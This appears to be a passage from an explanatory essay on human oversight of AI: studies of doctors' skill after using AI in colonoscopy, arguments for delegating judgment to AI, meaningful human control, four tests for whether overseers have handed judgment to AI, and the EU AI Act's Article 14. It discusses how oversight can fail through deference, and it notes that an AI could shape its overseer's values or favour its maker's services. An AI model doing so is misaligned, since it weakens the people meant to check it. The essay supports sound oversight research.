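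The part about shortcuts is convincing because it fits the experiments on approval prompts. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. Their evidence for lasting loss of skill relies heavily on self-reports and on studies of tasks such as essay writing, though medicine has more direct measurements.

### Did doctors lose skill after using AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies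 from the three months before the system was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who got used to the AI became less focused and less motivated without it.

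The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these colonoscopies as before. The rate with the AI on was also lower than the old unaided rate, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill, but a heavier workload or different patients could also have lowered both rates. The unaided rate fell much more among the five female doctors in the study, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which may be no change.

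*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial from June that year, is evidence against such a loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted those in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

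| | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

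Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be a habit that disappears with practice. That would help someone who gives up AI, but most overseers will keep using it, as the Polish doctors did, and will do so nearly every day.

### The case for letting AI judge

Few people with much responsibility judge everything themselves. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that officials may take decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could attend to them all. Officials also choose which papers reach the minister, describe the options and recommend one. The minister still answers to Parliament for the result, and most people consider this a reasonable way to run a government.

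The philosopher John Hardwig went further in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), arguing that trusting an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have judged all of its parts. If knowing something required personally holding the evidence, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig proposed instead that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it.

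On this view, it is a mistake to compare an overseer who uses AI with an imaginary person who gets no advice. The owner's opinions on sawmills already come from her accountant, trade magazines and the last salesman who called. Human advisers also set agendas and frame options, sometimes for their own benefit. If an AI judges refunds more accurately than she does, insisting on her own judgment would protect her sense of control but leave customers with valid claims worse off.

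A defender of delegation can still set conditions. The people affected should know that an AI made the assessment. The arrangement should be revocable in practice. The person who delegates should also endorse it, meaning she would still accept it after learning how the AI reaches its answers and how often it is wrong. If all these conditions hold, transferring judgment may be a sensible choice rather than a failure of oversight.

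### Where the comparison with human staff breaks down

The comparison holds for expertise and for workload. A minister can't check an engineer's calculations and the owner can't check a maritime lawyer's advice, so each has to judge whether the expert is trustworthy instead of the answer itself.

The comparison between AI and a minister's officials holds less well for second opinions. A minister who distrusts one official can ask another with a different background. But a thousand copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found that even models from rival companies share many errors.

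Officials also have something to lose, because a minister can dismiss them and an inquiry can make them testify. An AI has no obvious equivalent to dismissal, although its maker can be sued. The maker may also have an interest in the decision, for example if the owner asks the AI whether to buy more of the maker's services.

Hardwig's argument requires good reasons to trust the expert. For a surgeon, these include years of training in front of other surgeons, who could judge her skill. For an AI, they come mostly from tests, and someone who knows the right answers has to mark them. If people stop practising the work, fewer of them can mark the tests, and they also can't take the work back. A minister who dismisses an adviser can hire another because universities and junior jobs keep producing them. But a shop that has let AI agents do all its buying for ten years may find no human buyers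 to hire.

Some of the differences favour AI. The owner can give an AI the same file 50 times with the options in a different order, and can examine a record of every document it consulted, neither of which anyone can do with an official. If she runs these checks, she may be able to learn more about how the AI behaves than a minister ever learns about his staff.

### What meaningful human control requires

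The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a soldier might press a button without knowing what he was approving. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

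Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. If the owner cares about injuries, tracking requires her agents to drop a sawmill when its safety record worsens, whether or not she is watching. Tracing requires someone to know the agents well enough to foresee such cases and accept the blame when they go wrong. An owner who signs contracts she can't understand doesn't meet the tracing condition, even though a court could hold her liable.

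Under this definition, an AI that tracked the owner's reasons perfectly could make every decision and still be under meaningful human control, provided somebody met the tracing condition. But the writing experiments suggest that the AI could also shape those reasons. If months of AI summaries have taught her to care about price and forget about injuries, an agent that picks the cheapest mill is still tracking her reasons. The tracking condition should therefore count only reasons that she holds independently of the AI, or would keep after learning how it had influenced her.

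Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, put more weight on the human overseer, who must understand enough to recognise when to intervene and have the power to change what happens. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to do so.

### Four ways to test for a transfer

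**Planting known errors** shows how many a reviewer catches. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In the furniture shop, a colleague could slip 100 bad refunds into the owner's queue, half with an AI recommendation to approve and half with no advice. If she catches 45 of the 50 without advice but only 25 of the 50 with it, the recommendation is making her miss 20 more. The test would take her ten hours at six minutes a case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But planted errors need a known right answer, so they can't test her judgment about what is fair.

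One test is to **swap the adviser**, as Jakesch and colleagues did when they randomly gave people assistants with opposite opinions. The shop could take 200 old supplier contracts and give reviewers a cost-minded adviser for a random half and a safety-minded one for the rest, with both advisers presenting the same facts. Suppose reviewers approve 80 of the 100 contracts with the first adviser and 50 with the second. The best estimate is then that at least 30% of verdicts depend on the adviser, give or take about 13 points. The test works for value questions because nobody needs to know the right answer, but it can't detect a consideration that both advisers leave out.

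**Asking overseers to reconstruct their reasons can help show whether they relied on the AI.** A week after the owner signs the sawmill contract, a colleague could ask her, without the AI's summary in view, why she chose that mill and what would have changed her mind. If all her reasons appear in the summary and she can't name one fact from the contract itself, she probably relied on the AI. Bhat and colleagues' replays are a more thorough version of this check.

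But people are good at inventing reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. It would be safer for the owner to write down her view before she sees the AI's. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he does this with his own writing.

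Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer also lets somebody count how often people defer to the AI, though it doesn't stop them from deferring. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

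The owner could withdraw the AI, as in the Norwegian trial, by working unaided one day in ten and comparing her results with those from before she had it. If the AI normally lets her judge 400 cases a day instead of 40, her average would fall by 9%, to 364, but she would get some practice and find out whether she could still manage alone. If the shop would stop running within days without the AI, she can no longer revoke her decision to delegate.

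### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

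| Test | Closest duty in Article 14 | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | How many errors people catch |
| Swap the adviser | Stay aware of automation bias | Whether verdicts follow the adviser |
| Reconstruct reasons | Interpret the output correctly | Whether the reasons are the overseer's own |
| Withdraw the AI | Be able to disregard or stop the system | Whether anyone can do the work afterwards |

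The duties mostly describe what overseers must be able to do and don't set a standard for how well they must do it. Awareness is a particularly weak safeguard, since explicit warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

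*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to. It proposes that overseers show they can override the system and regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Practical ways to do this would be to plant errors for overseers to catch and to set days when they work without AI.

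Article 14 also covers only some uses of AI. If the furniture shop used AI to screen job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply, because the Act lists recruitment as high-risk. It wouldn't apply to the agents that choose sawmills and settle refunds.

Even for recruitment, the duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

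If AI output doubles every six months, it will grow more than sixfold during the first of those delays and sixteenfold during the second. An organisation that waits until the deadline to test its overseers may also have no record of how well they worked without AI.
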